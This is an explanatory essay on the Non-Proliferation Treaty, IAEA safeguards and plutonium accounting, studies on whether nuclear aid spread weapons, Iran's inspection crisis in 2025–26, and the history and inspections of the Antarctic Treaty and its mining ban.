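- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing countries.
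- Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

The IAEA's statute aims to benefit the whole world, but Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on the promise not to make bombs. A country that breaks this promise weakens its claim to help with peaceful nuclear energy.

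The obligations are uneven. A non-nuclear state must accept inspection from the start, whereas the disarmament obligation in Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors check compliance. The five nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspection only at civilian plants they choose. The world's stockpile grew for another sixteen years after the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. The cuts came mainly from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War. Russia halted inspections under the last of those agreements, New START, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

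### How inspectors account for plutonium

Nuclear inspection resembles an audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring and counting. The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is eight kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six, and the other two allow for losses in manufacture. Critics think the figure is too high, since a skilled designer can make a bomb with less.

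At a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, the central calculation is the material unaccounted for:

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant begins the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400 and ships 395. It should have 45 left, but inspectors measure 42, so three kilograms are missing. Somebody may have taken them, but plutonium also sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. If the combined error in the calculation has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the plutonium received, or four kilograms, a gap of three is ordinary.

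The inspectors therefore need a threshold, which they set at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 6.6 kilograms, to limit false alarms to one year in twenty. If somebody then removes eight kilograms, the calculated gap will average about eight kilograms but will exceed the threshold only 64 percent of the time. Detection is less likely at larger plants, because the error grows with the amount of plutonium while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

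| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium received in a year | 400 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Standard deviation at 1 percent | 4 kg | 80 kg |
| Alarm threshold | 6.6 kg | 132 kg |
| Chance of noticing a loss of 8 kg | 64% | 6% |
| Loss that inspectors would notice 95% of the time | 13 kg | 263 kg |

The large plant is about the size of the one Japan has been building at Rokkasho. If inspectors relied on this calculation alone, a loss of enough material for one bomb would set off the alarm barely more often than no loss. They therefore draw up balances more than once a year, install their own instruments in the pipework and use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved anything.

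Power reactors are much easier to check. Their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A used assembly contains four or five kilograms of plutonium, so two make up a significant quantity. But each assembly weighs about half a tonne and is dangerously radioactive.

Inspections can also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It aims to verify separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, so a government that acted just after one visit could finish the components before the next. For similar reasons, Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nobody can rely on the system to react quickly enough to a diversion. Safeguards are more useful for deterring governments that fear discovery than for stopping one that has decided to accept it.

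### The suppliers' club

India's test persuaded the main exporters to coordinate. Seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Canada, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, listed goods that members would export only under safeguards. The guidelines also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make fissile material for bombs.

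The United States went further the same year by making its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the recipient's nuclear facilities, including those the recipient had built itself. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, according to Miller. Many developing countries complained that a club of exporters was restricting the exchange that Article IV had promised them.

The restrictions did stop some sales. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology, each citing its energy programme. Miller reports that American pressure blocked the exports or tightened the safeguards in every case. South Korea comes closest to passing the test for restraint. Its government had begun a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It cancelled the purchase in early 1976 after the United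 States threatened to withhold support for its next power reactor and hinted at consequences for the alliance. South Korea had ratified the NPT in 1975, also under American pressure, so it had a treaty standard to meet, but it met that standard to protect the reactor and the alliance.

The exporters have made an exception for a country they wanted to do business with. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities. India put its civilian reactors under inspection but not its military ones. It closed the CIRUS reactor in 2010.

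### Iraq and the search for secret plants

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre to check the material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at that same centre. The earlier inspections had found no discrepancy in Iraq's accounts because Iraq had left the secret work out of them.

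American intelligence had also misjudged how Iraq would pursue a bomb. Miller quotes a 1983 Central Intelligence Agency report that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it soon obtained a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead pursued uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the war interrupted the work.

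The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997 and which each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium. This lets them look for undeclared work as well as check the declared stock.

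The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive agreement, the kind that the NPT requires, according to the agency's report as reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them had stayed in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material. Four countries (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had no comprehensive agreement in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

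### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

Political scientists have tried to test whether the sharing made nuclear weapons more common, but they have few cases. In the data Miller uses, only seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, so classifying two or three of them differently can change a result.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) provides evidence against sharing. It compares countries year by year and finds that those with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to seek and acquire the bomb, even after allowing for other influences such as wealth and conflict with other states. The effect appeared even for seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that aid lowers the expected cost of a weapon, so a leader who later feels threatened is more tempted to build one.

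Matthew Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), blames a much narrower kind of help. He counts only transfers of weapon designs, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or enrichment and reprocessing plants. There were about fourteen such cases in half a century, including Soviet aid to China and French aid to Israel. States that received this "sensitive" assistance were more likely to acquire the bomb. Kroenig was among those who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Their definitions differ in a way that matters for India, because a research reactor such as CIRUS counts as help in Fuhrmann's data but falls outside Kroenig's category.

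In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid. The agency's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment, training and expert visits in fields from medicine to mining. Brown and Kaplow separated projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the making and handling of reactor fuel, from the rest. They found that countries that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the agency, which is supposed to keep its aid from serving military purposes.

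Miller looks at power stations and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never sought the bomb. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which all had dangerous neighbours. Only five countries started an energy programme first and a weapons programme later: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Those five are about 15 percent of the 33 countries, and only Argentina had a power reactor operating before it sought weapons. In Miller's statistical tests, which cover 1954 to 2000, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to start seeking weapons or, once seeking them, to succeed.

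Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks two political effects offset this. Reactors, foreign contracts and safeguards give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. On this view, early fears about nuclear power led governments to adopt the controls that kept those fears from coming true.

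These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Miller studies power stations, which are usually large, visible and dependent on foreign fuel. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, which leave a country with skills and few ties to the supplier. India had both kinds of help, and its plutonium came from the research reactor. It is quite possible that power stations are fairly safe to export and reprocessing plants are very dangerous.

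The harder problem is that a government may seek training and reactors because it already wants a bomb, so aid and weapons could go together even if the aid had no effect. Suppliers may also sell power stations mainly to countries they trust, which would make energy programmes look safer than they are. None of these studies could assign reactors at random. The evidence against exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants is the most convincing, because these plants make the material a bomb programme most needs.

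Skills can also leave a country. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to make weapons. His main case is Tito's Yugoslavia, where scientists with foreign contacts could take their knowledge abroad.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether the NPT itself made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The countries that signed may have been the ones with no interest in a bomb, so Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments. They then compared NPT members with similarly inclined non-members, and members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The estimate may not account for a government that joins treaties readily but secretly wants a bomb. The result suggests that the NPT itself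 had some effect, but it does not separate the effect of the promise from that of the inspectors and suppliers behind it.

### Iran and inspection in late 2026

Iran accepted the NPT's bargain at the start and has since tested almost every part of it. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear work, and the IAEA then found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying at first but complied less as American sanctions tightened.

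On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Inspectors have still not seen the new one, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

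Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. At that enrichment, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. By November 2026, the agency had not checked Iran's stockpile for seventeen months.

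By November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian sites that the bombing had missed. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors. In June they returned only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr. That month the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that wider inspections would follow. Fighting resumed within weeks, and the wider inspections did not take place.

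On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto any penalty. In 1946 Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto in such cases. The procedure can work only when the great powers agree, as they did in 2006, when the council acted on the agency's report.

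In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued that inspection had become impossible. He cited two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend a duty when it becomes impossible to perform or when circumstances change fundamentally. He pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety and that one of the governments demanding access had bombed the sites. The European Union replied in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

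Najafi's argument is strongest for the weeks of bombing and weaker for the eight months between the two wars, when inspectors were working elsewhere in the country. Najafi told the board that Iran had never suspended its obligations, but Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law passed by its parliament. Iran has also refused to send an updated account of its material, although sending one would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. But it has reason to fear that the account would reach its enemies and give them a list of targets. Safeguards depend on a country believing that what it tells inspectors will not help somebody attack it, and two bombing campaigns have made that much harder to believe.

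At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions allow. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat of attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet.

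## The Antarctic Treaty from 1957 to today

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to let an international body run its atomic plants, but in 1959 it agreed to let American officials enter any Soviet station in Antarctica at any time and inspect anything there. The Antarctic Treaty, which gave them this right, also set aside a dispute over who owned the continent.

### Claims, stations and scientists

By the mid-1940s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Argentina. Australia's claim alone covered 42 percent of the continent. The British, Chilean and Argentine claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Britain relied on discovery and occupation, while Argentina and Chile also cited old Spanish rights under a papal bull of 1493 (Szpak, *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations*,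 2025). The United States recognised none of the claims. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces this policy to Charles Evans Hughes, a Secretary of State in the 1920s, who would not accept sovereignty over places that nobody could really settle.

The rivals pressed their claims mostly with maps, stamps and post offices, but they sometimes used force. In February 1952 Argentine soldiers fired machine guns over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay, on the Peninsula. The following summer Britain deported two Argentines from the nearby South Shetland Islands and had troops pull down Argentine and Chilean buildings. British and Argentine crews still played football at Deception Island, although they could not agree on which was the home team, according to Griffiths (2009) in *A miracle of politics and science*.

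The superpowers were also interested in Antarctica. In the summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent 4,000 people and an aircraft carrier south, with orders that mentioned "consolidating and extending United States potential sovereignty". In 1948 the United States proposed running the continent jointly with the seven claimants, which would have kept the Soviet Union out. The claimants refused because they would have had to renounce their claims. Chile suggested suspending the claims instead, an idea known as the Escudero Plan. In 1950 the Soviet Union announced its own interest in the continent.

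The International Geophysical Year, a joint study of the Earth by scientists from more than sixty countries, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries worked in Antarctica: the seven countries that claimed territory there, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The Americans built a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, and the Soviet Union built stations in the sector Australia claimed. The participants had agreed to set the claims aside during the project, but neither superpower planned to leave when it ended.

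The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to assert every claim it could justify. One general proposed applying the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against outside interference in the Western Hemisphere, until he learned that much of Antarctica lies in the Eastern Hemisphere. The State Department instead wanted to bring the Soviet Union into a demilitarised Antarctica, and Secretary of State Dulles won over the reluctant chiefs. In May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. After about sixty secret preparatory meetings, the conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959.

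The twelve governments that wrote "in the interest of all mankind" into the treaty deliberately left out the governments of most of the world's people. The Americans purposely kept the talks outside the United Nations, where India had tried to raise Antarctica in 1956 but had given up under pressure from the claimants. American officials did not want the non-aligned countries of Asia and Africa to have a say, and Paul Daniels, who planned the treaty at the State Department, hoped to keep communist China out altogether.

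### What the twelve governments agreed

The central provision is Article IV, which turned the Chilean idea of suspending the claims into law. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can create, strengthen or weaken a claim. An Argentine school on the Peninsula therefore doesn't strengthen Argentina's claim, or weaken Britain's if Britain ignores it. The Soviet Union at first opposed any mention of claims, but Griffiths reports that Richard Casey, the Australian external affairs minister, changed a Soviet deputy foreign minister's mind at a meeting in Queensland in March 1959. In practice, most states apply their own laws to their nationals in Antarctica, so an American at an American station follows American law even on land that New Zealand claims.

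In return, the claimants wanted assurance that nobody would threaten them from land they claimed but could no longer police. Article I therefore reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature". *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that the bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests listed in the article are only examples of what is banned. The article does allow military personnel and equipment for science or other peaceful work. Armed forces fly planes and sail ships for many national programmes, including the American one.

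Article V, the ban on nuclear explosions and radioactive waste, still allows nuclear reactors.

Article VII allows inspectors to enter stations, board ships and aircraft where they load or unload, and inspect from the air. It also requires every country to announce its expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. The United States insisted that each country be allowed to inspect alone, because it had found inspection by mixed teams difficult during the Korean War. Herman Phleger, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the inspections would be useful practice for future agreements on nuclear tests and disarmament.

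Article IX sets up regular meetings of the consultative parties. They can recommend measures on peaceful use, research, inspection and the protection of wildlife, but a measure takes effect only when all of them have approved it. The twelve original signatories have permanent votes, while later members keep theirs only as long as their research continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica*, the treaty now has 58 parties, 29 of which have a vote.

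### The right to peaceful explosions

All twelve delegations accepted from the start that the treaty would ban weapons tests. On 19 October, four days into the conference, Argentina proposed banning every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. The US Atomic Energy Commission's Project Plowshare was studying nuclear explosions for digging harbours and canals and for scientific research. Phleger, who also chaired the conference, objected that nobody should restrict science in Antarctica before knowing what nuclear research might offer. Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed that the conference was the wrong place to settle the matter, and Argentina withdrew its proposal the next day.

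The other southern countries kept objecting to nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Australia pointed out that the winds would carry any fallout over its people. Chile thought it contradictory to reserve a continent for peace while allowing explosions that might kill people in neighbouring countries. Argentines were still upset about the ARGUS tests of 1958, in which the United States had set off nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic.

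On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise under which a country could carry out a peaceful nuclear explosion after notifying and consulting the others. Phleger liked it because consulting the others did not give them a veto. Eleven delegations accepted it, but the Soviet Union did not. Its delegates argued that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, so the treaty should ban all nuclear explosions or leave the subject out.

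That position appealed to the southern governments. On 10 November the Argentine Congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosion in Antarctica, and the next day Argentina's delegation demanded a permanent ban. The Soviet Union then offered to allow explosions if every voting member consented. This would have given Moscow the kind of veto that Baruch had rejected in 1946, and Phleger was visibly angry. A member of his delegation warned that the United States risked appearing to fight for nuclear explosions in the Antarctic, and the State Department authorised Phleger to accept. Within a week the Soviet delegates had changed their position again.

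On 24 November Phleger gave up the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty". Four days later all twelve delegations agreed on Article V. Under that article, if all the voting members join a wider agreement on nuclear energy, its rules apply in Antarctica too.

The United States entered the negotiation determined to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and left without it. The ARGUS tests had shown that it could have used that right, but it is less clear that it ever would have. Project Plowshare had no plans for Antarctica, so the United States gave up an option it valued rather than an actual project. American officials realised late in the conference that the Atomic Energy Commission had never taken a special interest in explosions there. They also judged that a ban on an empty continent would not affect nuclear weapons anywhere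 else. Plowshare never produced a clean or economical explosion, and Article V has probably not prevented any explosion that would otherwise have taken place.

The ban on radioactive waste imposed a more tangible burden. In 1962 the US Navy started up a small reactor at McMurdo, the largest American station. The reactor had 438 recorded malfunctions in ten years, and an inspection in 1972 found cracks. The Navy took it apart and shipped it home. Between 1975 and 1979 the Americans also dug up the contaminated soil and sent most of it to California for burial. Cost and breakdowns explain why they closed the reactor, but they most likely removed the soil out of respect for Article V. Britain gave something up as well, since its delegates had wanted to keep Antarctica available as a dump for radioactive waste.

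Phleger conceded the ban because of pressure from neighbours who feared fallout, from a hostile Argentine public and from Soviet tactics, not because of the preamble's words about mankind.

### Inspections since 1963

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964 and included two Soviet stations in its tour. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the inspectors to remember that all the countries concerned had been friendly and cooperative. CSIS counts 60 inspections up to February 2020. At least two more have followed, by Australia in December 2023 and by the United States in January 2026.

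| Country | Inspections | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | More than any other country; eight before 1985 |
| Australia | 12 | Five of them since 2010 |
| Britain | 8 | 138 sites, more than any other country; seven of the eight were joint |
| China | 2 | 1990 and 2015 |
| Russia | 2 | Both in 2012, with the United States |

The American total comes from Muntean's *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (2026), the Australian total from the Australian Antarctic Program, and the others from CSIS. Claimants tend to inspect their own sectors, where they have ships and aircraft and want to know what foreigners are doing. Only two of Britain's eight inspections went outside the British claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected outside theirs.

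The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists at least 29 facilities that nobody had ever inspected. Nearly all were camps, refuges or small stations that operate only in summer, and Australia argued that inspectors with limited money should concentrate on large facilities. But the list also includes Progress, a Russian station open all year, although an American and Russian team had inspected the nearby Chinese and Indian stations in 2012. The American inspection of January 2026 covered Progress.

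Other stations have waited decades for a second visit. Australia's 2023 inspection of Dumont d'Urville, the main French station on the coast, was the first there since 1995. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) says such gaps are usually due to distance, weather and expense. Inspectors also tend to announce their visits in advance for safety. In 2020 an American team gave the stations on its route about 36 hours' notice.

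That team visited South Korean, Italian and Chinese sites on the Ross Sea. It saw every part of each station and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. The Italian and South Korean stations had some military personnel, which the treaty allows. The inspectors worried most that an emergency at a neighbouring station might tie up people and aircraft from McMurdo. They also urged China to finish the environmental assessment for its new station, which China did in October 2021.

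Much of what inspectors now report is of this kind. In the decade before 2014, teams from 15 countries visited more than fifty stations and recommended measures such as fire alarms, better waste handling, and shared power and water supplies. When Britain and eight other countries proposed that stations report what they had done about such advice, some governments replied that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty. The editorial *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015) complains that the meeting agreed on little more than a searchable archive of the reports.

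Countries comply less well with the duty to give advance notice. By 2023 only ten of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. CSIS notes that hardly any country supplies the required information on military personnel and equipment.

### Whether anyone wanted a base

No country has built a missile site in Antarctica. Supporters of the treaty credit its inspections, while sceptics argue that no country wanted to build one there.

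Some people at the time did think a base was possible. Phleger recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles could have reached southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand from Antarctica. In October 1959 *The New York Times* warned of a Soviet "Antarctic Albania" with launching pads. These were fears about what a rival might do, and Beck, in *Fifty years on*, finds that governments were less interested in putting weapons on the continent than in keeping the other side from gaining an advantage there, which Beck calls a "negative strategic utility". Missiles and submarines of the time had limited range, and the ice made any military use harder. Soon afterwards both superpowers had missiles that could cross the world from home, which removed most of the remaining reason for a polar base.

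The treaty probably worked because neither superpower had much reason to build a missile launching site in Antarctica unless it thought the other was building one, and inspections made that easy to check. There were only 13 inspections before 1985, on a continent one and a half times the size of Europe. But a launching site needs ships, fuel and a great deal of construction, so even occasional visits would have made one very hard to hide. The inspections still look too infrequent to have stopped a determined government, and the treaty has no penalties, so inspectors who found a missile could only have published the fact.

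Among themselves, the negotiators did not claim to be generous. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, wrote that nobody should believe that "such altruism was in the minds of the negotiators". He thought they feared chaos over the territorial claims and stood to lose more without a treaty than they gained from one. In July 1959 Henry Dater, an American official, noted that uncommitted countries were watching to see whether the United States could lead work in Antarctica that would benefit all mankind. He added, "Science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out". The Pentagon accepted the treaty partly for its propaganda value, and on condition that it set no precedent for outer space.

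The claimants gave up more than the superpowers did. Argentina, Chile and Britain had all used or threatened force on the Peninsula within the previous decade, and under Article IV they stopped trying to remove one another. The treaty faced a hard test in 1982, when Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands. The last British operation retook Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty's boundary at 60° South. Neither side took the fighting across that line, although both had stations beyond it on land that both claimed. They had little military reason to, and winter had set in, so the treaty doesn't fully explain their restraint.

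### Malaysia's challenge and the question of minerals

The treaty does not mention mining. Any rule on mining would have had to specify who could issue licences and who would collect the royalties, questions that Article IV was meant to avoid. Those questions became harder to avoid after 1973, when oil prices rose and an American drilling ship found traces of gas under the Ross Sea. In June 1982, as the Falklands war ended, diplomats from the consultative parties, including Britain and Argentina, met in Wellington to begin negotiating rules for mining.

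Three months later Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. Governments had just finished writing the law of the sea convention, which made the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and Mahathir wanted the United Nations to take up the world's uninhabited land next. He argued that countries which had sent explorers to Antarctica had no better title to it than colonial powers had to their colonies. The Antarctic Treaty invoked the interest of all mankind, but 14 governments took all the decisions under it. A country had to do research in Antarctica to get a vote, and few poor countries could afford to.

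Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got the "Question of Antarctica" onto the General Assembly's agenda in 1983. The consultative parties answered that any member of the United Nations could join the treaty, that it had kept the peace for twenty years, and that a new regime would reopen the dispute over claims. In 1985 Malaysia's supporters began to pass resolutions by majority vote, and from then on most treaty members refused to take part in the voting. The consultative parties also admitted some of the countries that might have led the opposition. India and Brazil became consultative parties in 1983 and China in 1985. From 1983, treaty members without a vote could attend the meetings as observers.

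Malaysia never got a United Nations body for Antarctica. The General Assembly went back to adopting resolutions on Antarctica by consensus in 1994, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-voting member. Mahathir's criticism of the treaty system was fair, but he had nothing to offer that would persuade seven claimants and two superpowers to give up control. His campaign probably made the treaty's members more open, but it did not make them share anything.

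Meanwhile, the mining talks had led the consultative parties, by then twenty, to adopt the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988. It would have banned mining in any area until a commission agreed by consensus to open it. A committee of ten countries, with seats reserved for the claimant, the United States and the Soviet Union, would then have set conditions and issued permits for that area. Mining could have gone ahead without settling who owned the ore. Countries outside the treaty would have had no guaranteed share of the proceeds.

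The convention never came into force because it needed every claimant to ratify it. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American station and leaked diesel into a bay inhabited by penguins and seals. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. In May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his country would not sign, and France soon took the same position. Environmental groups had campaigned hard, and Press and McGee credit such groups with a significant role in the eventual ban. Australia's treasurer, Paul Keating, also objected that the convention might bring no royalties from land that Australia regarded as its own.

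Australia and France proposed protecting the continent instead, and within two years the other consultative parties agreed. The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection in Madrid in October 1991, and it took effect in 1998. Its Article 7 reads, "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

The mining ban may not have deprived anyone of much. Nobody had found a deposit worth mining under kilometres of moving ice, and no company was waiting for a permit. Szpak observes that governments put legal agreements ahead of competition while they had no viable commercial access to the minerals. As with peaceful nuclear explosions, the parties gave up an option. The United States, the last important government to agree, held out in 1991 until the others gave it a way to leave the ban later.

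### What can change in 2048

Neither the mining ban nor the treaty itself will expire in 2048, although newspapers often report that one or both will. People made the same mistake about 1991, the year from which any consultative party could ask for a conference to review the original treaty. Beck recalls that the treaty's supposed end came up in questions after almost every talk on Antarctica in the 1980s. Even Paul Daniels, who had helped to create the treaty, wrote that it would last thirty years. In 1991, nobody asked for a conference, and the parties issued a declaration celebrating the treaty's anniversary.

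The consultative parties can already lift the mining ban at any time if they all agree. In January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, a second route opens:

1. Any consultative party may ask for a review conference.
2. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. That means at least 20 of the 26.
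3. A change that ends the mining ban must come with binding rules on whether, and under what conditions, anyone may mine.
4. The change takes effect only when three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26.

Any one of the 26 can therefore still block mining by not ratifying. The exit that the United States obtained is available only if a conference has adopted a change. If that change is not in force three years later, any country may leave the protocol by giving two years' notice. A government that wanted to mine lawfully by this route would have to win the vote in 2048 and then wait until at least 2053.

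### Surveys, satellites and blocked decisions

Russian surveys already test the limits of the exception for scientific research. Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, found that Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral explorer, has led surveys in Antarctica and the surrounding ocean since the protocol took effect. Its survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, stops at Cape Town on the way. Rosgeo told the newspaper in 2021 that the work was legal science, although the company has often described it in commercial terms. Seismic surveys use sound waves to map the layers of rock under the seabed. The same map can help a geologist work out how the continents broke apart and help an oil company decide where to drill, so an inspector on the ship would learn little about the survey's purpose. Publishing the data promptly would be better evidence of scientific intent. Russia has not begun to mine,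 which is the only activity Article 7 clearly forbids. In 2023 the United States led an effort at the treaty meeting in Helsinki to reaffirm the mining ban.

Military equipment raises a similar problem. Szpak reports that in 2013–14 a logistics expert from the Chinese army went to Antarctica to support BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and that China's annual report to the other parties left out the military role. Ground stations in the far south make such systems more accurate for both fishing boats and missiles. GPS, which the US military runs, also has both civilian and military uses. Researchers suspect that Russia's satellite facilities in Antarctica also serve military purposes. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, a former White House official said that Washington was concerned about Chinese stations with both civilian and military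 purposes.

Article I bans military measures but does not specify whether a receiver counts as one when an army uses its signal. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an Antarctic inspector cannot tell by looking at an antenna who will use its data. Press and McGee suggest more aerial inspection and fuller reporting, which would show what equipment is present but not what it is for. China and Russia are both expanding in Antarctica. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* describes plans to build a sixth Chinese station and to reopen Russkaya, an old Soviet station, with a new airfield.

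So far the United States has responded by using the treaty. In January 2026 its inspectors spent five days at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, and the State Department reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. Muntean, a former State Department adviser on Antarctica, took this as a sign that the Trump administration would not change course soon. Congress gave polar research and operations $700 million for 2026, more than the $500 million the administration had first requested.

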